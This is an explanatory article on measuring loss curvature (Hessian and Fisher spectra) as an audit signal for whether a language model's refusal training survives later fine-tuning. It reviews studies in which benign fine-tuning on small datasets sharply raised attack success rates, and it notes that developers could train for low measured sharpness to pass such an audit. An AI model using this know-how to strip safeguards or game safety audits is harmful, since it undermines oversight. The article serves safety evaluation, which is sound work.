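# Curvature monitoring as an audit signal for brittle safety training

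## Safety training, fine-tuning and curvature

Curvature monitoring means measuring how sharply a language model's loss curves around the model's current parameters, and treating a high reading as a warning. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the loss is the quantity that training reduces. If a small change to the parameters makes a model's safety behaviour much worse, further training may destroy that behaviour even when nobody intends it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, hope for "predictive diagnostics" of this kind for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

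### What safety training does, and how fine-tuning weakens it

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Pretraining doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add this afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals and raise the probability of those refusals. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Flat refusal is no longer the only goal of safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which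 penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. Experiments on fine-tuning still mostly measure whether the model answers a harmful request or refuses it.

Customers then fine-tune the finished model on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that harmless data can weaken refusal in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

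Newer models show the same weakness, though less uniformly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose by at least 10 points. Most of the runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank additions to them. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Fine-tuning on maths problems or medical questions mostly did not, though the maths problems raised the attack success rate by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Runs that differed only in their random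 seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one version of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples and another on about 10,000. Both versions then refused every harmful request in the test. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised their attack success rates to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively, while LoRA raised them to 24.5% and 11.0%. Full fine-tuning also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 14 to 16 points, so a careful customer might have rejected these models.

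Durability is how well safety behaviour survives a stated amount and kind of further training, and a brittle model is one with low durability. The training needs to be stated because results can vary widely with it. In the LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues, attack success rates for the same Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.3% to 59.0%, depending mainly on the data.

### A loss with two parameters

Imagine a model with only two parameters, a and b, and one job, which is to refuse a certain harmful request. Its safety loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusal: close to 0 when refusal is nearly certain, and larger as refusal becomes less likely. Let the released model sit at a = b = 0, and let the loss nearby be

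L(a, b) = 0.05 + 25a² + 49ab + 25b².

The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. Here it is (50a + 49b, 49a + 50b). It points in the direction the loss increases fastest, and training steps go the opposite way. At the released model both slopes are zero, and the model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which give the rate at which the slopes change as the parameters move. In this example its rows are (50, 49) and (49, 50). An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For a Hessian, that factor is the curvature of the loss along the eigenvector. Raising a and b by the same amount is one eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 99, because multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix gives (99, 99). Raising a while lowering b by the same amount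 is the other, with an eigenvalue of 1. These two eigenvalues make up the spectrum, and the larger is the sharpness. The curvature is therefore 99 times as large when the parameters move together as when they move in opposite directions.

For a model with eight billion parameters, the Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that even a few of its columns are often too much to store. They add that a neural network's Hessian is usually indefinite, so some eigenvalues are negative and the loss curves downwards in the corresponding directions. Most of the other eigenvalues are typically close to zero, but a few are large.

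### The cost of an update

Fine-tuning moves the parameters from θ to θ + d, where d is the whole update. The second-order expansion estimates the safety loss at the new point from quantities measured at the old one:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian, both at θ. The term gᵀd multiplies each parameter's slope by the change in that parameter and sums the results. The term ½ dᵀHd is the directional curvature (the second derivative of the loss in the direction of d) times half the squared length of the update.

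Now take a step of length 0.1 in the two-parameter model. If a and b rise together, the loss grows by ½ × 99 × 0.01 = 0.495, and the probability of refusal drops from 95% to 58%. If a rises and b falls, the loss grows by 0.005 and the probability barely moves. The distance is the same and the cost differs 99-fold. (At 58%, a model that always gives its likelier answer still refuses. Attack success can therefore stay level while the loss climbs, and then jump.)

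When g is zero, the increase in loss is at most half the sharpness times the squared length of the update. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) used this bound in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* to study how networks forget an old task while learning a new one. They noted that the bound is exact only when the update lies along the sharpest direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random update hardly overlaps with any single direction, so the whole spectrum of eigenvalues matters more than the largest one. If the toy model had a billion parameters, with one eigenvalue of 99 and the rest zero, the bound for a step of length 0.1 would still be 0.495, but a random step of that length would increase the loss by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ on average. Sharpness therefore threatens safety only if fine-tuning moves along the sharp directions. Springer and colleagues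 argue that it does, because the path of fine-tuning bends towards those directions.

The assumption that the gradient vanishes may not hold for a real model. Mirzadeh and colleagues drop the gradient term because their networks have converged on the old task, but a released chat model was trained on many objectives at once, and its safety loss need not be at a minimum. Suppose the toy loss had a slope of 1 along its flat direction. A step of 0.1 up that slope would then raise the loss by 0.1 through the gradient and 0.005 through the curvature, so an audit of the Hessian alone would miss nearly all of the increase.

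The other assumption is that the update is small. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked its movement along a "danger direction", which they had found by training a copy on harmful data. Over the first 6.0 units, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed, and the score fell sharply to below 1. This pattern does not refute the expansion, because a quadratic curve also changes slowly at first. But Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model tolerates drift only within a limited region, and curvature at the starting point does not measure how far that region extends.

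### The Fisher matrix

Many studies measure the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian. It is computed from answers that the model itself generates to a set of prompts. The outer product of the gradient of each answer's log-probability with itself is a table of all pairwise products of the gradient's entries. The Fisher matrix is the average of these tables, and its eigenvalues are never negative. It measures how fast the model's output distribution changes as the parameters move. More precisely, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that it is the Hessian of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

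To link curvature to safety, Springer and colleagues assume an idealised case in which the model's answers already follow exactly the distribution its developers want. The gradient term is then zero, so a small update d raises the safety loss by ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on safety prompts.

The empirical Fisher, a related matrix that takes less compute, uses fixed target answers where the Fisher matrix uses the model's own samples. Kunstner and colleagues warn that, despite its name, it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix and may not capture curvature at all. For example, suppose a model with two parameters, a and b, refuses with probability p, and the log-odds of refusal are a + b plus a constant. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is then 2p(1 − p), while that of the empirical Fisher, with refusal as the fixed target, is 2(1 − p)². As p rises from 95% to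 99%, the Fisher value falls about fivefold, from 0.095 to 0.020, and the empirical value falls 25-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0002. Guo and colleagues define sharpness by the empirical Fisher with refusals as targets, so some of any drop they measure after safety training could reflect more confident refusals.

### Three losses, three curvatures

A gradient or a Hessian always belongs to some particular loss, and a released model has at least three worth measuring.

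| Loss | Data | What its curvature describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Ordinary text | How much a movement of the parameters costs general language ability |
| Safety loss | Harmful requests with the desired answers | How much the same movement costs safety |
| Fine-tuning loss | The customer's examples | How the slopes that drive fine-tuning change along the way, and so where its path bends |

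Much confusion comes from mixing up the three Hessians, which are different matrices at the same point in parameter space. A direction that is flat for one loss may be sharp for another. In the toy model, when a rises and b falls, the pretraining loss might be steep in that direction while the safety loss is flat. So the claim that "flat models forget less" can't be tested unless the loss is specified. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) gives the local rule that damage to old behaviour depends on the old loss's Hessian along the direction of adaptation. The new data affect that damage through the direction and length of the update.

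The safety loss alone can only partly predict how well safety training survives fine-tuning, because the result also depends on the fine-tuning data. Cao and colleagues started all their LoRA runs from the same Llama-3.1-8B model, and so from the same safety Hessian. After fine-tuning on instruction data, the model answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests, but after fine-tuning on maths or medical data it answered at most 1.4%. No single number computed from the safety loss before fine-tuning can match both outcomes. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports the same effect in a simpler setting, where forgetting of a fixed first task varied significantly with the choice of second task. A curvature check could still rank models against one another under a given kind of fine-tuning.

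### What an audit signal must do

An auditor needs to measure curvature before downstream fine-tuning, because a change that appears only afterwards may help explain the damage but comes too late to serve as a warning. The auditor usually doesn't know what data the customer will use, and the people who later deploy the model may know little more. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that download fine-tuned models from public hubs with incomplete information about how the supplier made them, and do not repeat the original safety training.

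The signal must also rank models by how well their safety will survive later fine-tuning, which an ordinary safety test at release fails to do. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7B built with different safety data. They gave harmful answers to 7.00%, 6.67% and 6.67% of test requests before fine-tuning on Alpaca, and to 44.67%, 41.33% and 39.67% afterwards. That final spread is no wider than the typical difference between seeds in the newer experiments, so it is weak evidence about which version was more durable. The results of Guo and colleagues count more heavily against release tests, which would have ranked the less durable model first. The standard Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 6.2% of harmful requests, and the version trained on 256 extra safety examples answered none. After fine-tuning on 100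 Alpaca examples, the standard model answered 75.4% and the other version 85.7%. With LoRA the gap was larger, at 2.4% for the standard model and 24.5% for the other version. These figures are averages over only two seeds.

A release rule needs a threshold that carries over from one model to another, so ranking is not enough. A sharpness of 50 would have to mean roughly the same thing in an 8-billion-parameter Llama as in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. It may not, because sharpness depends on the units in which the parameters are written.

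Instead of measuring curvature, an auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model and test it. The LoRA recipe of Cao and colleagues takes 200 training steps on 1,600 examples, followed by a test on 288 harmful requests, which is a small job for anyone who trains these models. A curvature check has to take less compute than that or detect something a trial run would miss, such as a weakness to data that nobody thought to try.

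Finally, the signal has to stay valid when developers know that auditors use it. A developer who must meet a sharpness limit can train for low sharpness, which may improve the measurement far more than it improves the model. In the toy calculation with the empirical Fisher, for example, raising the probability of refusal from 95% to 99% cuts the measured sharpness 25-fold, but the parameters need to move only 56% farther before the model becomes more likely to answer than to refuse.

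## What measurements of Hessian spectra have found

An auditor who measures a sharpness of 50 needs to know whether 50 is unusual and what could have produced it. Researchers have measured Hessian spectra for about ten years, first in small image classifiers and more recently in language models. Most of this work concerns the ordinary training loss, so it shows what a normal spectrum looks like but not how durable a model's safety is.

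### Image classifiers

Sagun and colleagues plotted early Hessian spectra in 2016 and 2017. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, describes their networks as orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, with only thousands of parameters. Some had two hidden layers of 30 units each and classified synthetic points. Others had one hidden layer of 70 units and recognised handwritten digits. Most eigenvalues formed a continuous mass near zero, called the bulk, and a few outliers were much larger. The number of outliers often equalled the number of classes. Sagun and colleagues concluded that the architecture affects the bulk, while the outliers depend on the data.

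Papyan tested whether this pattern holds in larger networks by training VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, on several standard image sets with ten classes each. The spectra again had a bulk centred on zero and, arguably, ten outliers. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of passes over the data, so the network had not reached a local minimum of the loss. The spectra also differed clearly in magnitude between training and test images, so curvature measurements depend on which of the two is used.

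Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tracked the spectrum throughout training. They used two families of image classifier, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and the much larger ImageNet. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of training. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In one trained ResNet-32, these small eigenvalues still made up almost half of the sum of the absolute values of all the eigenvalues.

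The outliers depended heavily on batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch of examples. Networks without it had outliers much farther from the bulk. Ghorbani and colleagues compared two ResNet-32 networks that differed only in whether those averages came from the current batch or from the whole data set. The network that used whole-data averages had strong outliers and trained much more slowly. The largest eigenvalue was roughly the same in both networks, so an auditor who recorded only that value would have missed the difference.

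### The Gauss-Newton part and the residual part

The outliers and the bulk come largely from different terms of the Hessian. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. For one example, applying the chain rule twice gives

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ rₖBₖ

J contains the derivative of each score with respect to each parameter, and S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. The error rₖ is the network's probability for class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. Bₖ is the Hessian of the score for class k. Averaging the per-example Hessians gives the Hessian of the whole loss.

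JᵀSJ is the Gauss-Newton part, the curvature the loss would have if the scores were linear in the parameters. Its eigenvalues are never negative, and for this kind of loss it equals the Fisher matrix. The sum over k is the residual part, which comes from the curvature of the scores themselves. Each term in the sum is multiplied by an error, so the residual part is zero for an example that the network fits exactly.

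Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its log-odds of refusing a harmful request are a × b. If both parameters are 1.72, the model refuses with probability 95%. The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0.28 in the direction that raises both parameters together, and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The residual part has eigenvalues of −0.05 and 0.05 in the same two directions, so the full Hessian has eigenvalues of 0.23 and 0.05. The residual part slightly reduces the larger eigenvalue and accounts for all of the smaller one.

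Papyan found the same split in VGG11 when he computed the two parts separately. The Gauss-Newton part had outliers at almost the same positions as the full Hessian, while the residual part had no outliers but supplied most of the bulk. The residual part's spectrum was almost symmetric about zero, as in the toy example, and its density fell off as a power of the eigenvalue's size. The residual part was never negligible and was sometimes the larger of the two. An auditor who measures the Fisher matrix will therefore see the outliers but may miss much of the bulk.

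Counting dimensions helps explain why so many eigenvalues are near zero. With ten classes, each image can contribute at most nine non-zero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. A training set of 50,000 images can therefore produce at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues. In a network with 28 million parameters, at least 98% of the eigenvalues of this part must be exactly zero.

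### Why the outliers match the classes

Papyan then explained where the outliers in the Gauss-Newton part come from. For a photograph of a cat, training uses the gradient of the loss for the label "cat", but one can also compute the gradient for the label "dog" or "ship". If there are C classes, each photograph has C such gradients. The Gauss-Newton part is a weighted sum of the outer products of these gradients with themselves, where each weight is proportional to the probability that the network gives to that label.

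Sorting the gradients by true class and supposed label gives C² groups. For example, the gradients for all the cat photographs with the supposed label "dog" form one group. Each group has an average gradient, and averaging these over all the wrong labels for each true class gives C class means, one for cats, one for ships, and so on.

The Gauss-Newton part then splits into a term for the class means, a term for the scatter of the group averages around their class mean, and a term for the scatter of individual photographs around their group average. (The gradients with the correct label add a further term, but they average out to almost nothing once training has converged.)

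A sum of C outer products has at most C non-zero eigenvalues, so the class means can produce at most C outliers. They produce outliers if they are large compared with the scatter, and Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, found that they are. Group averages with the same true class lay close together, and the means of different classes lay far apart. He could predict the sizes of the outliers from the class means with a small error, without calculating the eigenvalues of the full matrix.

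Papyan (2020) tested the explanation in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* by training VGG11 on part of CIFAR-10 and removing one term at a time. Removing the class means eliminated the ten outliers, removing the scatter of the group averages eliminated a separate small cluster of eigenvalues, and removing the scatter of individual photographs eliminated the main bulk. This is stronger evidence than a matching count, because each feature of the spectrum disappeared along with its supposed cause.

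The structure takes time to form. In networks trained on ImageNet, the group averages clustered first by supposed label and only later by true class. The change came around the 10th pass over the data in VGG16 and the 18th in ResNet50.

On this account, an outlier corresponds to a distinction that the network has learned from its data. The outlier's size also depends on the network's confidence, because the weights on the class means come from the probabilities of the wrong labels. As the network assigns more probability to the right labels, those weights fall and the outliers tend to shrink. For the same reason, a model's Fisher matrix shrinks as the model assigns more probability to refusing.

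### Sharpness and the learning rate

The training recipe influences sharpness too. At each step, gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, from the parameters. Along a direction with curvature λ, the gradient is λ times the distance from the bottom of the valley, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so the parameters jump across the valley but land closer to the bottom. With λ = 250, the factor is −1.5, and every jump lands farther away. The boundary is λ = 2/η, which is 200 here.

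Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks often train at this boundary, which researchers call the edge of stability. As Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, sharpness typically rises during gradient descent on the full data set (progressive sharpening) until it reaches 2/η, and then oscillates around that value. Suppose two developers train the same network on the same data, one with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.001. If both runs reach the edge, their sharpness will be about 200 and 2,000. The tenfold difference comes from the learning rate and is not evidence that one network's behaviour is more brittle.

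Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. For Adam, the boundary applies to the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian rescaled by those step sizes, so the sharpness of the ordinary Hessian can be far from 2/η. Small batches add another limit, because the random choice of examples can itself make training diverge.

An auditor can't simply correct for the learning rate with a formula, either, because curvature has fallen in some experiments and risen in others when the rate was lowered. When Ghorbani and colleagues cut the learning rate of a ResNet-32 after 40,000 steps, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially and stayed smaller. Meterez and colleagues saw curvature grow as the learning rate of their language models decayed. Lowering the learning rate raises the boundary, which limits how sharp a network can become while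 training stays stable, but a network can also stay well below it.

### Language models

A language model is a classifier with very many classes, because at each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. If the explanation for image classifiers carries over, a language model's Hessian should have thousands of large eigenvalues.

Meterez and colleagues found such a group. They trained models with 150 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They estimated the spectra with 1,200-step runs of the Lanczos method, long enough to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. For batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum split near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of the larger eigenvalues lay mostly in the unembedding layer,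 which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The rest were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With batches of 1,024, this split, the most prominent feature of the spectrum, disappeared. They think that Adam's rescaling cancels it when batches are large.

Below the split, the eigenvalues followed a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^−α. The exponent α was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton part and 0.65 for the full Hessian, and did not depend on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling. When α is close to 1, an eigenvalue ten times farther down the ranking is about ten times smaller, but there are ten times as many eigenvalues of that size. The eigenvalues ranked from 100,000 to 1 million therefore add about as much to the total curvature as those ranked from 1 million to 10 million. The average increase in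 loss from a random update depends on this total, so sharpness predicts it poorly.

The power law had appeared earlier in image classifiers. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, plotted the top 6,000 eigenvalues of LeNet, a small network, against their rank on logarithmic scales. Trained networks, unlike untrained ones, gave a nearly straight line with a slope of about −1, from which around ten outliers deviated slightly. The statistical tests covered only about the top 1,000 eigenvalues, and they show that the data are compatible with a power law, not that a power law produced them.

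If the power law holds, it limits which directions an auditor can track. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues shrink faster than the eigenvalues, and when a gap is small, a slight change in the Hessian can rotate the eigenvectors a lot. The bound on this rotation is 10,000 times looser for the 1,000th eigenvector than for the 10th, by the estimate of Xie and colleagues. A few of the sharpest directions may stay recognisable as training continues, but a single direction deep in the bulk probably won't.

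Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, extended the power-law result to large language models. They found that the power law can predict how well a language model generalises during training, while sharpness measures, which often work for image classifiers, become "nearly useless". In a more cautious version of the abstract, they write that the power law can often predict generalisation "in some occasions" and that sharpness measures "largely fail". Generalising to new text is different from keeping safety behaviour through fine-tuning, but the result is a reason not to assume that sharpness predicts the same things in language models as in image classifiers.

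The largest eigenvalues can also have a trivial cause. With batches of 1,024, Meterez and colleagues found extreme positive and negative outliers in the preconditioned Hessian. The outliers' eigenvectors lay entirely in one type of layer, the one that feeds information into the model's feed-forward blocks. The suspected cause is neurons that almost never activate. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which is close to zero for these neurons, so the rescaling greatly inflates their curvature. If this is right, the largest eigenvalue came from parameters that hardly affect the model on most text.

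The same researchers tested how close their models were to the edge of stability. They froze the curvature at a checkpoint and resumed training on the resulting quadratic model, with learning rates and batch sizes from a quarter to four times the original values. Most training took place within a factor of two of settings that would make it diverge. The learning rate set the limit for large batches, and sampling noise set it for small ones. Cai and colleagues (2026), who studied language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, had found that training with small batches was not close to the edge. Meterez and colleagues reply that those tests lasted at most 50 steps, and that 50 small batches contain too little text for the instability to show.

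### How far the quadratic picture holds

Meterez and colleagues also tested how far a second-order expansion of the loss stays accurate during pretraining. At each 10% mark of a run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation that used the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. They trained on this approximation for another 10% of the token budget and compared the result with ordinary training.

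Near the start of training, the approximation failed almost immediately, but later it did much better. With batches of 64, the approximation built 80% of the way through training predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for another 5.2% of the training budget, or about 156 million tokens. The one built at 90% stayed that accurate for 8.4% of the budget. These figures come from runs with a decaying learning rate, and the approximation tracked training very poorly when the rate was constant.

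This is encouraging for the second-order expansion, because finished models come from the end of training, where it worked best. But the continued training used the same kind of data and the same optimiser as before, whereas fine-tuning switches to other data and often another learning rate. A good fit to the pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee a good fit to the safety loss.

The measured spectrum also depends on how much data is used to compute it. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) measured the spectrum of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its training text. With less text, the top eigenvalue was larger and more of the spectrum was negative. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, so the effect may fade once the sample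 is large enough. Safety data sets are often tiny by comparison, so the same model could look sharper when its Hessian is computed on a few hundred harmful requests than on many thousands.

Most of the detailed measurements come from models much smaller than the ones people use. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates a spectrum for a model with 120 billion parameters, though with only 10 Lanczos steps.

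### Differences between parts of a model

A single spectrum for the whole model doesn't show the large differences between its parts. According to Meterez and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the spectra of different blocks of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, vary widely. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to design a version of the Adam optimizer that needs less memory.

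The Hessian itself has a matching, nearly block-diagonal structure. Its large entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and entries that link parameters in different blocks are close to zero. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the number of classes as a main cause of this pattern. Language models have tens or hundreds of thousands of classes, so the pattern may be especially strong in them.

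*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) gives an intuitive reason for the blocks. Parameters on a connected path through the network multiply one another, as a and b did in the toy model, which creates a non-zero Hessian entry. Parameters on unconnected paths have little or no effect on each other's slopes. A typical block belongs to one row of a weight matrix. Transformers also have blocks that follow their attention heads, which work in parallel. The block-diagonal pattern persists throughout training.

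The eigenvalues of a perfectly block-diagonal matrix are those of all its blocks, so the model's sharpness is the sharpness of its sharpest block. Suppose the sharpest block is in the unembedding layer, with a top eigenvalue of 500, and refusal depends on another block whose top eigenvalue rises from 5 to 50. The model's sharpness stays at 500, but an auditor who measured the blocks separately would see the tenfold rise.

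### Memorised text and shared computation

Sharp and flat directions also seem to serve different functions. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, estimated the loss curvature of language models on a random sample of training text, using an efficient approximation called K-FAC. It then removed the flattest components of selected weight matrices.

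The edited models lost most of their ability to recite memorised text, with accuracy on pure memorisation tasks falling to between 3% and 16% of its original level. Logical reasoning stayed the same or improved slightly. Arithmetic and factual recall got worse, although the models could still set up a word problem correctly before making a mistake in the final calculation. Goodfire concludes that flat directions tend to carry memorised text and other rarely used patterns, and that sharper ones carry computation shared by many tasks.

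An experiment on image classifiers supports this. Goodfire gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%. It gave the correct label for 66.5% of the affected images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%. Choosing which layers to edit, and how strongly, required a small set of known memorised examples.

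The apparent conflict with earlier research, in which the loss on a single memorised example was unusually sharp, comes from averaging curvature over the whole data set. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one example in 100,000 and none for the others would have an average curvature of 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every example would have an average of 1. The first direction would therefore look 100 times flatter over the whole data set, even though it is 1,000 times sharper for the one example that depends on it.

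The same thing could happen with refusal, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text. If refusal relies on weights that little else uses, the directions that matter for it will look flat in the spectrum of the pretraining loss, however sharp they are for harmful requests. Those directions may look sharp in both losses if refusal relies on shared computation instead. The tasks in Goodfire's account don't include refusal, so they don't show which possibility is closer to the truth. The safety loss could be sharp even when the spectrum on general text is flat.

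### Reading an outlier in an audit

Sharp directions matter only if training moves the model along them. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient lay in the ten sharpest directions, but that it was nearly at right angles to the path towards the parameters that training eventually reached. The likely explanation is that steps along sharp directions jump back and forth across a valley in the loss and largely cancel, while lasting progress happens in flatter directions.

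Meterez and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They estimated how much loss training could still remove along each eigenvector of the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix. In the part of the tail that they could resolve, each tenfold range of ranks held roughly six to eight times as much of this loss as the range before it. Much of the loss that training could still remove therefore lay in directions of low curvature. Fine-tuning on new data could behave differently, since the new loss has its own sharp directions.

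There is also little reason to connect a typical outlier with refusal. The known outliers arise from distinctions between classes or tokens, from the optimiser's settings and perhaps from inactive neurons. Some may even be a good sign. In Papyan's 2020 analysis, classes are easier to separate when their means are well separated from the bulk, and he proved that the ratio of outliers to bulk predicts a simple classifier's error rate. For the same reason, a model that has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones might have an outlier for that distinction.

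A fair comparison would use models with the same vocabulary, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size, measured on the same data. Comparing one model before and after safety training comes close, although safety training uses its own training settings and usually makes the model more confident. If a new outlier eigenvalue appears, an auditor can shift the parameters a short distance in both directions along its eigenvector and test whether the model still refuses. If it does, the outlier's size alone doesn't justify calling the model's safety brittle.

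## Estimating the spectrum of a large model: cost and accuracy

Testing an outlier in this way requires both its eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store, so researchers compute its products with a series of vectors and infer the spectrum from the results. This makes the extreme eigenvalues practical to compute even for very large models, but the bulk near zero remains hard to measure.

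### Hessian-vector products

A Hessian-vector product, Hv, is the Hessian multiplied by a vector v. It gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Software that can differentiate a loss once can usually differentiate it again, which is enough to compute Hv without forming the Hessian. The program computes the gradient g and keeps a record of how each entry depends on the parameters. It then takes the dot product gᵀv, holding v fixed, and differentiates it with respect to the parameters to get Hv.

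In the two-parameter safety loss from earlier, the gradient g is (50a + 49b, 49a + 50b). If v is (1, 0), then gᵀv is 50a + 49b. Its derivatives, 50 and 49, form the first column of the Hessian. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, estimates that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as two gradient computations.

If the auditor already has a particular fine-tuning update d in mind, a single Hessian-vector product, Hd, is enough. Its dot product with d gives dᵀHd, the curvature term in the second-order expansion of the safety loss. The spectrum is useful when the auditor doesn't know the update in advance.

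Automatic differentiation works poorly with the software that runs large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, explain that fast attention routines such as FlashAttention typically lack the second derivatives that automatic differentiation needs. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, switched FlashAttention off and placed whole layers on different GPUs, because the usual way of splitting a model across GPUs discards the record of how the gradient depends on the parameters. This placement leaves most of the GPUs idle at any given moment. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol puts the time for each Hessian-vector product at about three hours on eight GPUs.

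Finite differences avoid both problems. Granziol and Juarev, in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, shift the parameters a short distance ε along v, compute the gradient, and do the same in the opposite direction:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

This takes two ordinary gradient computations. Each GPU shifts only the parameters it already holds, so the method works with standard software for splitting a model across GPUs. One product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer. Another test in the same paper reports 9 seconds for a Qwen model of that size, with batches of 64 sequences instead of 80. The smaller batches don't fully explain the difference, so 22 seconds is only a rough guide.

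### Choosing the step size

If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, the two gradients are almost identical and rounding errors swamp the difference. Granziol and Juarev derive an error bound in which the first effect scales as ε² and the second as 1/ε. From this they estimate that the best ε is 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻¹ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits.

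In their experiments, steps smaller than the formula's worked better. On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum had no clear outliers and resembled that of a random matrix. An auditor who used the formula's step of 10⁻² could therefore mistake a failed measurement for evidence that a model has no unusually sharp directions.

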